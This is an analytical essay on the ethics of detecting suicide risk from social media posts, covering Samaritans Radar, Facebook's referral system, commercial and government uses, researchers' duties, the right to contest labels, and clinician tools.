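Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. When an account that a subscriber followed tweeted certain words or phrases, the tool emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support. Samaritans (2014) presented this as a second chance to notice a friend's call for help among the 500 million tweets sent each day. Joe Ferns, a director of the charity, argued that failing to address distress online risked driving the discussion underground.

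According to Samaritans, users with mental-health problems warned that Radar, the charity's Twitter-monitoring app, would lead people to censor their tweets and that bullies could subscribe as easily as friends. A bully would then get an email whenever the target seemed most vulnerable. Samaritans never notified the people being monitored or asked for their consent. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, as ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* describes, but only if they had heard of Radar. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised, closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

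The blog post Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces a letter from the UK's data-protection regulator to the charity. Radar's website had told users that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The regulator replied that an email from a respected suicide-prevention charity carries weight that the original tweet does not, especially when the person is in no distress. It cited media reports suggesting that only 4% of alerts were genuine. The developers had spent a year on the software and tried it on many people, but most of the testers had some connection with the project.

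The regulator concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. It also noted that it had received no complaints showing that anyone had suffered damage in the few days Radar ran. Radar's failure is strong evidence that people object to secret monitoring by their followers, but nobody measured how many people it hurt or helped.

A better design would let users name the person they want a service to contact. Instagram's newer alerts are partway to this design. Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for terms*, reports that the platform tells parents who already supervise their children's accounts when the children repeatedly search for terms associated with suicide or self-harm. These alerts are based on searches, not posts.

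### Telling the police: Facebook's detection system

Facebook began using machine learning to look for suicidal posts in 2017. In *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, Card (2018) explains that early versions flagged too many harmless posts, such as jokes about homework. The engineers improved the classifier by training it on posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged safe. It also uses the time of day and the replies, because comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts. A trained employee then reads each flagged post and may show the user helpline numbers or, if danger seems imminent, contact the local authorities.

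The system looks for posts that suggest immediate danger. An engineer quoted by Card says the company is "not trying to make a mental health diagnosis", and this approach avoids mistaking depression for an emergency. But the training labels are still reviewers' opinions of posts, and the company has not published how often those opinions were right.

Facebook, now Meta, has mainly published counts. Rosen's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks (visits by emergency responders to see whether someone is safe) in a month. A year later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), a Facebook executive cited 3,500 reports to responders, about ten a day, as a sign of how well the technology was working. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) gives more than 19,000 referrals for 2025,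 about 52 a day. That figure may include posts that other users reported, which the 2018 figure excluded.

A growing number of referrals could mean the system finds more people in danger or sends more responders to people who are safe. To show which, Meta would have to publish how many referrals led responders to someone at risk, how many people responders took to hospital against their will, and what happened to everyone afterwards. Advisory Board (2019) describes a New York Times review of four police reports that suggested the system did not always work as intended. In one case the newspaper reported, an officer made a woman have a mental-health check even though she repeatedly said she did not intend to harm herself. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, cite her case and argue that Facebook should open its algorithms to independent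 evaluation, as drug companies must do with new medicines.

The police in Uttar Pradesh told Srivastava that alerts from Meta had helped them prevent 1,597 suicide attempts between January 2023 and November 2025. The Tribune's *UP cops prevent suicide in 8 minutes after Meta alert* (2026) puts their count at 3,011 lives saved by the end of May 2026. The second figure implies about 1,400 rescues in six months, after roughly 1,600 in the previous 35. Neither article explains the jump, which could reflect more alerts or a looser definition of a rescue. The police also can't know how many of these people would have survived without their help.

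Srivastava's interviews show how much depends on who responds. Officers with no counselling training talked to people about their own struggles or about famous cricketers. In one false alarm, police went door to door showing a student's photograph. By the time she told the officers she had posted her video only to get views, her neighbours had learned that the police thought she was suicidal. A plan to provide telephone counsellors was still under discussion, and an officer asked what would happen if someone attempted suicide again a month later.

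### Advertisers, insurers, employers and governments

The actions described so far are meant to help the person flagged. But an advertiser, insurer or employer usually wants the label for its own benefit, so a more accurate label can harm the person more.

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for advertisers, that described how the company could tell when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, combined data. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers at such moments, for example by showing beauty products to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta said her testimony was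 false.

The document is good evidence that Facebook staff saw commercial value in teenagers' moods. It does not show which advertisements any teenager saw, and neither the document nor the testimony measures the effect on teenagers. Meta has said since 2023 that it uses only teenagers' age and location to choose their advertisements, but outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

Insurers have judged people's mental health from their posts without any software. In 2009 a Canadian woman on sick leave for depression told CBC News that her insurer had stopped her benefits after seeing Facebook photographs of her at a party and on a beach. The insurer said it would not end a claim solely because of Facebook. Using a classifier that labels people healthy because their posts look cheerful would apply the same reasoning to many more people. An insurer that needs to know whether a claimant is ill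 can ask for a clinical assessment, which the claimant can see and respond to. An employer has even less need for a label because it can ask whether an applicant can do the job.

Governments now monitor posts with AI too, though the known US programmes target opinions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) reports that in 2025 the immigration enforcement agency sought contractors to analyse "behavioral and social media sentiment", and that the State Department announced AI checks of student-visa holders' accounts. Neither programme is described as looking for mental illness, but software that scores posts as negative could still mistake a depressed student's bleak writing for hostility. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to stop federally funded law-enforcement agencies from running sentiment analysis on whole populations.

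### When researchers see signs of danger

A researcher checking labels may find a post from someone who seems about to attempt suicide. Halsband and Heinrichs use five conditions from medical ethics to decide when someone has a duty to rescue another person. That person must be at risk of serious loss. The rescuer's action must be necessary to prevent the loss, likely to succeed, and free of significant risk or burden to the rescuer. The expected benefit must also outweigh any harm or burden to the rescuer.

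Facebook has been compared to a company whose cameras monitor bridges for damage. The company has no duty to search its pictures for suicidal people, but an employee who sees somebody climb over the railing must call for help. By the same reasoning, a research team has no duty to scan posts for emergencies, but it must respond if a member reads a post from that morning describing a plan for suicide that night. A depression score of 0.71 isn't enough for the team to know that there is an emergency, and a post from 2019 is too old for a rescue.

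Privacy safeguards can make it impossible to respond to a worrying post. A team that has removed usernames doesn't know whom to contact, and researchers who use the RSDD dataset have promised not to contact anyone in it. A team that collects current posts should therefore decide beforehand who will assess a worrying post, how quickly, and who can look up the account. Reporting the post through the platform's tool is often the best first step, since the platform may have contact details and trained reviewers. The team should avoid implying that it watches posts around the clock, in case someone relies on it for help.

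Doctors must also keep patients' information confidential, with the main exception of patients who seem to be a danger to themselves or others (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021, *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*). Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may disclose information without consent, where the law permits, to protect someone from harm. They must give opinions on a person's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination or, if that isn't practical, explain the limits of their information. A psychologist who labels strangers' tweets can say that a tweet describes hopelessness, but should not present this as a diagnosis of its author.

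Platforms make similar judgements without owing users the same duties. Celedonia and colleagues suggest that the law should treat platforms as "information fiduciaries", which would have to act competently, keep information confidential and put users' interests first. A platform with these duties could still call an ambulance because of a label, but could not use that label to sell advertising.

### Seeing, contesting and erasing a label

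Before Ruth's brother can challenge a label, the operator has to tell him about it. The notice could state that a service has analysed his posts and invite him to log in for the result. It should not repeat the harm by including the words "you are depressed" in an email that his family might open. Logging in through the labelled account would also prove that the account is his, and a pseudonymous user would not have to reveal his name.

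A person who has been labelled should be able to log in and see the label, its date, the posts that influenced it most, the classifier's error rates and everyone who has received the result. Without this information, they would find it hard to use the right to contest a profile that Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose. They might reply, for example, that the sad posts were song lyrics, and someone who can change the label should consider that reply. The operator should not require them to prove that they are well, because that would take a clinical assessment, and the operator labelled them without one.

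A person who has been labelled will often want the label removed. The operator then has to delete the score, tell every recipient to delete it, and stop the software from labelling the person again. This requires keeping the person's account name on a list of accounts not to score, which the operator should store separately and use for nothing else. Data-protection law gives people in the EU rights to see, correct and erase such data, with exceptions for research. But erasure cannot undo a police visit or an employer's decision, so people must have a chance to object before anyone takes the most intrusive actions, except in an emergency.

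### Tools that patients choose to use with a clinician

Many of these problems are smaller when a patient and a clinician agree to look at posts together. The patient already has a diagnosis, knows about the analysis and can explain a strange result, and a false alarm may lead to no more than a phone call.

De Choudhury describes such a project with Northwell Health, a US health-care provider. Since 2018 the researchers have recruited more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders who agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. To detect changes, the software compared each patient's posts with that patient's own posts from periods of relative health, rather than with those of healthy strangers. In tests on past data, it detected 79% of relapses a month ahead, with a specificity of 71% and a positive predictive value of 66%.

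Those three figures are consistent only if about 42% of the periods tested were relapses, far more than a clinic would see in an ordinary month. If five of a clinic's 100 patients were heading for a relapse, the software would flag about four of them and 28 others, so one alert in eight would be correct. Calling 32 patients a month may be worthwhile to reach four before they need hospital treatment, but automatically changing all their prescriptions would be reckless.

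Tools for clinicians are still at an early stage. In *Designing a Clinician-Facing Tool for Using Insights From Patients’ Social Media Activity* (2020), Yoo, Birnbaum and colleagues spent six months designing three rough prototypes with four clinical researchers. The last prototype replaced the graphs with a plain-text list of what had changed since the patient's previous visit. The team did not test whether it improved patients' care.

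Patients seem fairly willing to share their data. Yoo and colleagues cite one survey in which 99 of 133 therapy patients with social media accounts would share posts with a therapist who was worried about them. In another study, 88 of 109 people with psychotic disorders were open to sharing their data with clinical researchers. A patient may still find it hard to refuse a request from the person who controls their treatment, so the clinic should make clear that care will continue either way and let patients withdraw at any time. It also needs to tell patients who reads the alerts at weekends, because a patient who believes someone is always watching may post about a crisis instead of calling for help.
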